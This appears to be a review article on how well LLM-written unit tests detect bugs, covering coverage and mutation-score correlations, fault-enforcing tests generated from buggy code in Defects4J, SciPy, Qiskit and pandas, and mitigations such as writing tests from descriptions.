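The table gives Pearson correlations with the share of real bugs detected, for suites written from the fixed code. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Zhao and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 weak and those from 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

| Score, averaged over methods | Pooled | Within one model | Across models |
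|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | weak | 0.863 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | weak | 0.493 |

Statement coverage is nearly the same as line coverage. Modified condition coverage is stricter than branch coverage, and for an `if` with two conditions it requires all four combinations of true and false.

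Across models, branch coverage and raw mutation score both predicted bug detection well. The squared correlation for branch coverage shows that a linear fit accounts for about 74% of the variation in bug detection between settings. Its rank correlation of 0.761 means that in roughly seven out of eight pairs of settings, the one with higher branch coverage also detected more bugs.

Within one model, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation. Averaging over 100 methods doesn't explain this, because averages of random draws should correlate about as strongly as individual methods do. Knowing that a model's suite covers one method better than another helps very little in predicting which of the two bugs it will catch.

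Raw mutation score ranked the models no better than branch coverage did, and the two scores correlated strongly with each other, at 0.821. Branch coverage takes less computation to measure, since mutation testing has to run tests against every mutant. The normalized mutation score did worse across models, and its correlation with bug detection was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that it ignores mutants in code that the suite never runs, so a model can score well by thoroughly testing a small part of each method.

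The strong correlations also depend on giving every method equal weight, as the table does. When Zhao and colleagues instead calculated one overall share from all the branches or mutants, the correlation across models fell to 0.542 for branch coverage and 0.622 for raw mutation score. A few long methods could dominate that overall share.

The 13 data points are few and not fully independent, since two models appear twice and several share a developer. Even if they were independent, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage and 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage. A positive relationship is therefore likely for both, but the apparent advantage of branch coverage is less certain. Inozemtseva and Holmes found the types of coverage almost interchangeable and suggested that developers use the simplest. The types agreed less closely in the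 model-written suites, so Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting more than one.

### Why suite size matters less here

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that models detect more bugs simply because they write more tests. Across models, the number of tests had a correlation of around 0.4 with bug detection, which was not statistically significant. In the pooled draws, the correlation between the number of tests and raw mutation score was just 0.031.

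They then fixed the size by keeping 3, 5 or 10 random tests from each suite and leaving out suites with fewer. These are the correlations with bug detection across models:

| Tests kept per suite | Branch coverage | Raw mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

The correlations fell, but much less than in the earlier studies. Statement coverage was less robust, and with three tests its correlation was only 0.205.

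Zhao and colleagues think the difference comes from how the suites were built. The earlier researchers drew tests from a pool for a whole project. Each test exercised a different part of the program, so a larger suite almost automatically covered more code and caught more faults. In this study, a model wrote each suite for one method, and the number of tests probably reflects how many behaviours that method has, so ten tests for a complicated method may be no more thorough than three for a simple one.

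This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' objection that size is a by-product of what developers are trying to test. They also point out that the number of tests measures size poorly, because a developer can split one long test into many short ones without checking anything more.

### Results for tests written from buggy code

When the models had read the buggy version, coverage was no longer more than weakly correlated with bug detection, whether within one model, pooled or across models. The paper doesn't report the individual figures. The calculation across models uses only 13 points, so the true correlation could be moderate, but the other two calculations use far more data and also show weak correlations.

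One of the 318 methods shows how coverage can fail to predict bug detection. `StringUtils.equals`, from the Apache Commons Lang library, should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returns false when one is an ordinary string and the other is a `StringBuilder`, a type for text that a program is still assembling. A model given the fixed code wrote a test asserting that "abc" equals a `StringBuilder` containing "abc". When given the buggy code, the same model wrote a test with the same inputs but asserted that they are not equal. Both tests run the same lines on any given version, so they get the same coverage, but only the first detects the bug. The second passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code.

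Ordinary mutation testing can't distinguish between these two tests either. It requires a passing suite, so the tester has to drop the test that reveals the bug and keep the one that passes only when the bug is present.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, avoid this problem by counting a mutant as killed if its output on a test's input differs from the original program's, whatever the test asserts. This works without a passing suite, but it evaluates only the tests' inputs.

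They used it in an experiment in which models wrote both the programs and the tests. The researchers collected faulty programs for four sets of coding tasks, excluded 43,272 faults that almost any test would expose, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, for a total of 6,066. From a pool of generated tests, they then built suites with the highest possible coverage or mutation score. A suite triggered a fault if the faulty program gave a different output from the correct one on at least one input. On average, suites that maximized branch coverage triggered 38.9% of the faults, compared with 32.9% for statement coverage and 32.2% for mutation score.

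Each of the three kinds of suite detected only about 1–2% of the faults. The test inputs often triggered the faults, but the assertions accepted the wrong output. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers selected hard faults. The large difference between the triggering and detection rates is more informative, because both were measured on the same faults and tests.

### Uses of a coverage figure

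Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a suite can't catch a bug in code that it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find the parts of a program that need more tests, but advise against using it as a target. The newer results don't contradict this advice, because the prompt in the replication simply requested unit tests and didn't tell the models to maximize coverage. A developer who rewards a model for coverage may get tests like those in Suite A, which checked almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues leave open the question of when techniques that raise coverage or mutation scores also detect more bugs.

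Average branch coverage is a reasonable way to compare models that write regression tests for the same working code, but the evidence comes only from Java and a single prompt. The Defects4J tests may also have been in the models' training data, although the suites generated from buggy code differed substantially from those generated from fixed code, which suggests that the tests depended on the code in the prompt. Tests from newer models cover more code, and if all models come close to full coverage, average coverage will no longer distinguish between them.

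The comparison may not extend to tests from different kinds of author. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared model-written and human-written tests on real Python bugs and found nearly equal coverage but very different rates of fault detection. The models had context about the bugs, while the developers had written general-purpose tests, so the two sets of tests had different purposes.

Coverage helps little in deciding which of one model's test suites to trust, and it can't show whether a suite will find a bug in the code the model read when writing the tests. A developer who asks a model to test a program the model has just written needs to know whether the tests will find such bugs. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring this directly by giving models buggy code and counting how often their tests reveal the bug.

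## Tests written from buggy code: an experiment with 318 Java methods

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this on the 318 Java methods from their coverage study. When models read the buggy version of a method, they wrote more tests that enforced the bug than tests that revealed it. The researchers then had each model describe what the code was meant to do and write tests from that description without the code. These tests revealed bugs more often than they enforced them, but most of the bugs still went undetected.

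### How a model comes to assert the fault

To write an assertion, a model has to decide what a method should return for a given input. Its prompt usually contains several kinds of evidence, such as the method's name, its code, the comments and the rest of the class. If the code has a bug, it can conflict with the other evidence.

The bug in the `StringUtils.equals` example is the call `cs1.equals(cs2)`. In Java, a `String` is equal only to another `String`, so the call returns false for a `StringBuilder` with the same text. The fixed version compares the characters instead. A model that correctly traces the buggy code gets false, and if it treats the code as the definition of correct behaviour, it writes a test that asserts false.

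Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined whether models judge assertions by what the code does or by what it should do. They showed models a Java method and a test with a correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases they had seeded a fault in the method that would make the correct assertion fail. With the whole class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that the researchers added in a revision, accepted 92% and 65%, respectively.

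So the code influenced the models but did not fully determine their answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the researchers replaced the test and variable names in developer-written tests with labels like `test0` and `var0`. A warning that the code might be buggy made little difference. However, the faults were artificial, and the models judged assertions, which is a different task from writing them.

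Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests. On three sets of short Python problems, about 72% of the tests were correct when the prompt contained only the task description. Adding correct code raised this slightly, to 73.9%, while adding incorrect code lowered it to 47.1%, even though the description was unchanged. In a separate comparison, incorrect code from elsewhere lowered accuracy by 17.1 points relative to correct code, while a model's own incorrect code lowered it by only 8.5 points.

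On real Python projects, the share of bugs detected fell from 13.5% when the models read the fixed code to 7.1% when they read the buggy code. This result is tentative because it comes from only 41 tasks, which the researchers selected from 993 for having at least some correct tests written by the models. It also counts only suites in which every test was correct. When the researchers counted correct tests individually, detection fell less, from 35.3% to 31.0%.

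### Which tests the buggy code has misled

Huang and colleagues measured how far incorrect code misleads a model by counting the generated tests that the incorrect code passes. On the short problems, the incorrect code passed 34.8% of the tests generated from it, compared with 26.3% of the tests generated from correct code.

Zhao and colleagues object that most tests that pass on buggy code are good tests, because they check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect. In their experiment, each model wrote an average of 2,181 tests that passed on the buggy code, and 93.77% of these also passed on the fixed code. The other 6.23% were fault-enforcing, meaning that they passed on the buggy code but failed on the fixed code. This share ranged from 3.9% to 8.2% across models. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only the fault-enforcing tests as misled.

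This objection applies mainly to the 34.8% on its own. The difference between 34.8% and 26.3% is more informative because both groups include harmless tests, though possibly in different numbers. The harmless share may also have been lower in the Huang experiment, which used different programs and bugs. That experiment's figures for test accuracy and bug detection do not depend on this count.

### Results from buggy and fixed code

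These are the averages over the 13 model settings:

| | From buggy code | From fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 3,541 | 3,579 |
| Fault-enforcing | 138 (3.84%) | 16 (0.46%) |
| Fault-revealing | 104 (2.98%) | 304 (8.51%) |

All the percentages are low because most tests never reach the bug, fail on both versions or do not compile. But generating tests from buggy code made fault-enforcing tests about eight times as common and fault-revealing tests about a third as common. The 0.46% is a useful baseline because it shows that models seldom assert the buggy behaviour by accident. On average, the tests from buggy code enforced a fault in 62 of the 318 methods and revealed a fault in 45. Charoosaei and colleagues followed fault-enforcing tests through later changes to a project and found that they are hard to get rid of.

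Wrong assertions probably do not explain the whole loss. When given buggy code instead of fixed code, each model wrote 200 fewer fault-revealing tests but only 121 more fault-enforcing ones. Fixed code often contains a branch for the case that the buggy code mishandles, and a model that sees this branch may write a test for it. Without the branch, the model may never test that case.

Models with reasoning enabled did better than the other models on fixed code and worse on buggy code. They averaged 340 fault-revealing tests from fixed code, compared with 263 for the others, and 173 fault-enforcing tests from buggy code, compared with 97. OpenAI's o4-mini had the most lopsided result from buggy code, with 130 fault-enforcing tests and 36 fault-revealing ones.

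The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this is due to volume, since a model that writes more tests tends to write more of both kinds. When each kind is measured as a share of all the tests a model wrote, the correlation is 0.72, which is still strong for 13 settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models with a better understanding of code may be easier to mislead. This fits the `StringUtils.equals` example, where a model has to trace the code correctly to reach the wrong assertion, and a model that doesn't trace it carefully might guess instead.

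Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model writes programs and how much test accuracy it loses because of incorrect code. Given these measures, the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### How likely the model finds each test

Counting tests shows what models wrote, but two prompts can lead to tests that differ in many ways. Zhao and colleagues also held the test fixed and changed only the code in front of it. They then measured how probable a model found the test:

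- S(T, C) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the test, C is the code, and t₁ to tₙ are the test's tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The model assigns each token a probability, given the code and the tokens before it. The sequence score S is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero or below, and a score closer to zero means that the model assigns the test's tokens higher probabilities on average. Dividing by n keeps long tests from scoring worse just because they contain more tokens.

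The commercial models do not give access to these probabilities, so the researchers used three open models as scorers. Each scored only tests by other developers' models, since a model might favour its own style. These are the average scores from DeepSeek-V3:

| Kind of test | With buggy code | With fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | −1.21 | −1.31 |
| Fault-revealing | −1.30 | −1.23 |

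A difference of 0.10 per token adds up to 10 over a test of 100 tokens. If the logarithms are natural, the whole test becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Qwen3-Coder-Plus and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, and it held for the tests of every model they scored.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as evidence from inside the model, but the score uses only the model's output probabilities, not the process that produces them. A selection effect may also influence the scores, because most fault-enforcing tests came from prompts with buggy code, and any test may score somewhat better next to the code it was written for. The scores still support the counts, because they show that changing the code alone shifts which assertions a model assigns higher probability to.

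### Replacing the code with a description

Between buggy and fixed input, the models whose fault-enforcing tests fell most also gained the most fault-revealing tests. This suggested that a way to reduce one might increase the other. The method that Zhao and colleagues tried has two steps:

1. The model reads the method and its surroundings and writes a docstring, a formal comment that describes what the method is for and what it should do. The prompt tells the model to avoid quoting the code because it might be buggy.
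2. A new prompt contains this description, the method's signature and the surrounding parts of the class, but not the method's own code. The model writes the tests from this.

For `StringUtils.equals`, the model wrote a description from the buggy code. Then, without seeing that code, it wrote a test with a correct assertion that reveals the bug.

To find out which step matters, the researchers compared four prompts, all based on the buggy version. The last two columns give the number of methods, out of 318, with at least one such test:

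| Prompt contains | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with a fault enforced | Methods with a fault revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) | 62 | 45 |
| Description only | 113 (2.69%) | 187 (4.50%) | 48 | 73 |
| Neither | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) | 29 | 55 |
| Both | 146 (3.80%) | 122 (3.17%) | 61 | 52 |

When the prompt included both the description and the code, the models wrote tests that enforced faults in almost as many methods as with the code alone. Huang and colleagues had found much the same with task descriptions.

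Removing the code without adding a description cut fault-enforcing tests by more than half. The resulting tests also revealed bugs in 55 methods, ten more than tests written from the code alone, although slightly fewer tests revealed faults. A method's name and class can evidently be enough to work out what it should do. But only 57% of these tests passed on at least one of the two versions, compared with 81% of tests written from descriptions, so a developer would have to sort through many more bad tests to find the useful ones. A model still needs information about the intended behaviour to write many fault-revealing tests.

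The benefit varied between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's fault-revealing tests rose from 88 to 249. Qwen3-Coder-Plus, which had been one of the models least misled by the code, went from 157 to 194, and its fault-enforcing tests also rose slightly, from 80 to 91.

A more demanding prompt improved the descriptions. The model first had to look for places where the code contradicted the method's apparent purpose, and for missing safeguards such as null or boundary checks. It then described a corrected version of the method. Models without reasoning also had to list the mistakes and the necessary fixes before writing the description. With these descriptions, fault-enforcing tests fell to 87 and fault-revealing tests rose to 230, and the tests revealed bugs in 87 methods. The share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%, because the model sometimes invents a mistake or a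 fix.

The same analysis helped far less when the models wrote their tests directly, with the code still available. Of these tests, 3.85% enforced a fault, almost the same as the 3.84% of tests written from code alone, and 3.06% revealed one. Asking a model to look for bugs therefore doesn't seem to be enough if it still has the buggy code when it writes the assertions.

Repair loops increase the effect of the starting prompt. The researchers sent tests that failed to execute back to the model with the error message, up to three times. This added an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 fault-revealing ones when the model started from code, and 18 fault-enforcing tests and 36 fault-revealing ones when it started from descriptions.

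### When the description inherits the bug

A model that writes a description from buggy code can copy the bug into it. One of the methods builds the HTML for a tooltip, and the buggy version does not escape special characters in the text. In the basic description, the model wrote that the text should already be properly escaped, which made escaping the caller's responsibility. Of the tests generated from this description, three enforced the fault and none revealed it. After the more demanding prompt, the model wrote that the method itself escapes the text, and it produced five fault-revealing tests and no fault-enforcing ones.

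To see how common this is, one of the researchers and an outside annotator read 636 descriptions from the more demanding prompt, half written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Descriptions had reduced the number of methods with fault-enforcing tests the most for Gemini and the least for Qwen. The two readers labelled the descriptions independently and agreed well, then settled their differences by discussion.

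| Description | Gemini: methods | Fault enforced | Fault revealed | Qwen: methods | Fault enforced | Fault revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bug | 48 | 24 | 6 | 66 | 23 | 14 |
| Gives the corrected behaviour | 198 | 13 | 80 | 151 | 11 | 55 |
| Does neither | 72 | 6 | 14 | 101 | 6 | 17 |

Gemini copied the bug into 15% of its descriptions and Qwen into 21%. For each model, these descriptions account for more than half of the methods whose tests enforced a fault. Correct descriptions led to far better tests, but in the methods that had them, Gemini's tests still revealed the bug only 40% of the time and Qwen's 36%. A model can describe the correct behaviour and still fail to choose an input that tests it, or write a test that doesn't compile.

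A description is probably most likely to repeat a bug when nothing outside the faulty line contradicts it. The name `equals` and the types of its inputs strongly suggest that the method should compare contents. Nothing in the fee function similarly suggests where its boundary should be. If the code has `age > 65`, a model might reasonably describe a reduced fee for people over 65, and even a careful reading would not reveal that the developer wanted to include people aged exactly 65.

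The results may not carry over well to private software, because models may have seen the documentation and fixed code of the Defects4J projects in training, as well as the tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models were not simply recalling tests, because the descriptions improved the results even though they paraphrase the code. But a model could also remember what a well-known method is supposed to do, which would help it write a correct description. The researchers acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge needed for specialised or proprietary systems, and that a description of one method can leave out important facts about the rest of the program.

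### The cost on correct code

Developers usually don't know whether a method has a bug, so a method for writing tests has to work on correct code as well. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the fixed versions:

| Average over models | From fixed code | From a description of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that do not compile | 21.30% | 20.10% |
| Tests that fail on correct code | 37.45% | 39.04% |
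| Line coverage | 71.49% | 75.10% |
| Branch coverage | 66.61% | 69.58% |

The second row appears to include the tests that do not compile. On average, descriptions did little harm and slightly raised coverage, but the results varied widely between models. The share of tests that failed on correct code rose by more than eight percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, but fell by nearly seven for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The method also needs one extra call to the model for each description.

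### Oracles written from requirements

A description written before the code existed cannot contain a bug copied from it. Three studies from 2026 tested how well models write oracles from such descriptions or similar sources.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for the tasks in three Python benchmarks. For each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding programs that crashed or failed more than half of them. The models also wrote tests for each task. Unlike most test generators, the setup repaired only tests that failed to compile, so a test that failed because of the bug could stay in the suite. The tests detected 25% of the faults when the models wrote them from the task description, before any code, but only about 14% when the models wrote them after the faulty code.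 Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

This gain is similar to the one on Defects4J, though the bugs and the programming language are different. Working from a description also has limits, since the tests missed three quarters of the faults even when the models had not seen the code. A model can misread a task in the same way in its program and its tests, even if it writes the tests without seeing the program.

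Hamidi and colleagues, whose suites had detected only 1–2% of hard faults, also tried hiding the code. They gave models the task description and the inputs that triggered the faults, and asked for new assertions. Detection improved by around 6.6% on average, apparently in percentage points, which still left most of the triggered faults undetected. The models already had the right inputs and couldn't be misled by buggy code, so many of the remaining failures must come from getting the expected output wrong.

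Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote plain-language requirements for ten Defects4J bugs from the same library as `StringUtils.equals`. Five models wrote short programs to compute the expected results, without seeing the source code. The best, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own reading of the requirements on 89% of test cases and with the actual implementation on 86%. Three of the other four models also agreed more with the requirements than with the implementation. This is unsurprising, since the models had no implementation to copy. All five scored perfectly on a rule about time zones, but none did well on a rule that chooses a number type by counting digits.

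The study is a small pilot. Ma and Eisty derived each requirement from the change that fixed the bug, so it focuses on the behaviour that the buggy code gets wrong. This gives the requirements an advantage over real ones, which might not mention that behaviour if they were written before the bug was known.

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, seem to have found the opposite, that including more of the buggy code in the prompt leads to better oracles. They removed the assertions from tests that reveal 36 recent Java bugs and asked GPT-4o-mini and the coding model StarCoder to write new ones. With the whole buggy class in the prompt, 54% of the attempts revealed the bug, compared with about 40% with only the test or with the test and the buggy method.

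Much of this improvement came from more assertions compiling. Only 49% of attempts compiled when the models saw just the test, because they had to guess which methods existed, compared with 76% when they saw the whole class. Among the attempts that compiled, about 83% revealed the bug when the models saw just the test, 68% when they also saw the buggy method, and 70% when they saw the whole class. These shares are only suggestive, because the attempts that compiled may have been for easier bugs. The high success rates also depend on inputs that a developer had already chosen to expose the bug. A model writing its own tests would have to find such inputs itself.

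## Tests that keep bugs in place: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

A fault-enforcing test does most of its harm after it has been added to a project and other developers start to rely on it. Charoosaei and colleagues had a model write tests for faulty changes to three Python libraries, SciPy (for scientific computing), Qiskit (for quantum computing) and pandas. They then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later versions. In all three libraries, more tests enforced the fault than revealed it, and the enforcing tests almost never detected it later.

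### Keeping only tests that pass

Most test generators keep a test only if it passes on the code at hand. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe a typical example, TestGen-LLM, which adds tests to existing suites in three steps:

1. It discards tests that do not build.
2. It runs the others five times and discards any that fail even once.
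3. It discards tests that add no coverage.

Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a test may fail because of a fault in the code. But a wrong assertion is a more likely cause, and the tool cannot automatically tell the two apart.

Under this rule, no accepted test can reveal a fault already in the code, because any test that revealed it would fail. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*.

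Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, showed this effect on 287 faulty programs by students in a beginners' Python course. Two tools that discard failing tests threw away many sets of tests that failed on the student's program but passed on the reference solution. CoverAgent discarded 470 such sets and CoverUp discarded 400. Of CoverAgent's 287 final suites, 171 passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference. CoverUp completed only 91 suites, and 62 of them did the same. GitHub Copilot, which did not run its tests, produced only 12 such suites and 194 that revealed the bug. The tools also prompt the model differently, and a single test that enforces the fault makes a whole suite fail on the reference.

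The two tools had the same problem with a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. For over three years, its Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1. Given the faulty table, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### Faults in 145 merged changes

A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the project's maintainers can review and merge. Charoosaei and colleagues used 145 merged pull requests, 50 each from SciPy and Qiskit and 45 from pandas. In each one, the project's own tests had left some of the changed lines uncovered. The researchers treated the merged code as correct and proceeded as follows:

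1. **Seeding faults:** They made 60,780 mutants of the functions that the pull requests had changed and, where a method had changed, of the other methods in its class.
2. **Running the project's tests:** They dropped every mutant that these tests detected, since the developers would probably have noticed such a fault before merging. The tests detected 58.6% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas.
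3. **Checking that a test can catch the fault:** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw the original and mutated functions and had eight attempts to write a test that passed on the first and failed on the second. If it never succeeded, the researchers dropped the mutant, which might not have changed the program's behaviour at all. This left 17,538 faults.
4. **Generating tests:** The same model then saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It wrote a test to cover the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered those lines.
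5. **Classifying the tests:** The researchers ran each test on the faulty and the correct code.

An ordinary generator would discard a test that still failed after the sixth turn. The researchers kept these tests if they covered the changed lines, which shows what is lost by discarding them.

| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
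| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Passing on both | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Failing on both | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. They would make up a larger share of a real suite than the table shows, because the rule removes every test that fails on the faulty code. Of the remaining tests, 21% enforce the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

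The exact percentages are uncertain because each pull request contributed many faults and the results varied widely between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much clearer that fault-enforcing tests were the more common kind, since they had the larger share in 84 of the 99 pull requests where the two shares differed.

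In one SciPy example, the seeded fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Even without these tests, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

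The experiment can't separate the influence of the faulty code on the model from the effect of the repair rounds, which can turn a fault-revealing test into a fault-enforcing one. The ratio was much closer to even in the Defects4J experiment, where the models did not have to make their tests pass. This suggests that repair makes the problem worse, although the models, faults and programming language were also different.

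### What happens after later changes

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how long the fault-enforcing tests last by rerunning each one at the later pull requests in their sample from the same project. Each time, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test with and without the fault. At the end of the history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code.

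Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect their fault. All seven were in pandas, and they detected it because newer code happened to crash on it. The researchers followed the typical test for four to nine months, depending on the project, and the longest for 14 months.

These figures show that ordinary development rarely disturbs a fault-enforcing test. They do not measure how long a real bug would survive, because the researchers put the fault back each time and nobody was trying to fix it. The developers' own tests detected the fault at some later point in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% of the Qiskit cases and 7.6% of the pandas cases.

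The researchers also simulated projects that merge one faulty change after another. Starting from one pull request, they moved through the later ones and added a randomly chosen fault with its fault-enforcing test at each one, if one was available. All the faults stayed in the code, and by the end a simulated project contained 10 to 13 on average and at most 24.

At that point, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, depending on the project. The faults rarely interfered with each other. In 44,974 runs of a test on its own fault, the other faults made the test fail only 55 times. The developers' suite detected at least 30.3% of the faults in SciPy, 13.8% in Qiskit and 21.0% in pandas. The true figures could be as high as 57%, 34% and 41%, because some developer tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't attribute those failures to a particular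 fault.

Low detection was likely from the start, because the researchers kept only the faults that the developers' suite missed at the time of seeding. They describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, and a real project would probably not merge a fault with nearly every other change.

Tests from coding agents seem to build up in real projects. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Compared with other pull requests of the same size in the same project, those involving an agent had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests and lower odds of modifying or deleting them. The comparison doesn't show how many of the added tests enforce faults.

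### When someone fixes the bug

When a fault-enforcing test fails on corrected code, the developer may have to check the history of both the code and the test to find out which is wrong. A developer who trusts the test will reintroduce the bug.

Charoosaei and colleagues did not measure this effort. It may often be small, since a developer who has just fixed the boundary in the fee function knows what a 65-year-old should pay. It is probably larger when the failing test covers a part of the program far from the fix, or when the developer is unsure what the code should do.

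### The case for accepting only passing tests

The rule makes sense if the code is correct. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, distinguishes regression testing, which checks that behaviour has stayed the same, from conformance testing, which checks that behaviour meets an outside requirement. A test that records correct behaviour is useful for regression testing even without a written specification. Most of the tests in SciPy and Qiskit passed on both versions, so they would not hinder a fix.

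The 8% to 17% also applies only to changes that contain a fault the project's tests miss. If one merged change in ten had such a fault, about 1% to 2% of all the generated tests would enforce that fault. Maintainers might accept this in return for protection against later mistakes.

Developers of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas have found some of these tests useful. *Change And Cover* (Zhou and Kim, 2026) presents ChaCo, a generator that keeps only passing tests and assumes that the pull request has no bugs. Charoosaei and colleagues based their prompts on ChaCo. Zhou and Kim checked 12 of ChaCo's tests by hand and submitted them to the three libraries, whose developers merged eight and rejected two.

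One of the merged tests exposed an existing bug. It passed on the researchers' setup but failed in SciPy's automated checks, which also ran it with other array libraries, and the developers fixed the code. The rule therefore excludes only faults that show up in the environment where the generator runs the test.

### Seeded faults and missing reviews

Seeding faults gave the researchers thousands of cases with a known correct version, but the faults may be unlike the ones developers make. Charoosaei and colleagues read the fault-revealing tests and found that many had caught obvious, unrealistic mutations. They also kept only faults that the model could detect when given the correct code. Seeding and filtering the faults this way probably both make the fault-revealing share too high. The filtering may also raise the fault-enforcing share, because a test can enforce a fault only if it uses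 an input on which the correct and faulty versions differ.

Real bugs in the student programs and in Defects4J also led to fault-enforcing tests, so seeding does not cause the problem. It is still unknown how often real bugs in large Python projects lead to such tests. Stronger models may give different results, since they might detect more faults but could also be better at making a test pass on faulty code.

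The other main assumption is that developers accept generated tests without checking them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests by coding agents and found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had only AI reviews. The true share without human review may be lower, because a developer can read an agent's work before submitting it and leave no record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 56% reported inspecting agents' changes, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

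Reviewers may also miss wrong assertions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge assertions for short functions. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. These assertions stated general properties of a function's output, which are harder to check than a single expected value.

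The programmers in that experiment could also assume that the function was correct. A reviewer who assumes the same about faulty code will approve a fault-enforcing test, because the test matches what the code does. Charoosaei and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the pull request description.

They also suggest that generators report failing tests as possible bugs. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. Their system looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change, and filters out likely false alarms. The researchers asked the engineer whether the change in behaviour was intended. Of 41 enquiries, eight led to confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.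 Because each test has to pass on the old code, this approach can find behaviour that a change breaks but cannot check a feature that the change introduces.

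## Why more tests stop finding more bugs: TCGBench

Models can easily write more tests for a weak suite, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that this helps only up to a point. The share of wrong programs that their generated suites rejected rose quickly with the first tests, then levelled off well below 100%. They attribute this to repetition among the tests and give a formula for the limit. The tests do repeat each other, but the formula doesn't explain the limit well. Some bugs never show up on the kinds of input a model tends to choose, however many tests it writes.

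### Suites scored on wrong contest submissions

Their benchmark, TCGBench, contains 1,840 problems from three programming-contest sites, AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Contestants submit programs, and the site runs them on its own private tests. For each problem, the researchers collected an average of about 37 submissions that the site had rejected for giving a wrong answer or running too slowly. They then checked whether generated suites rejected them too, using two scores:

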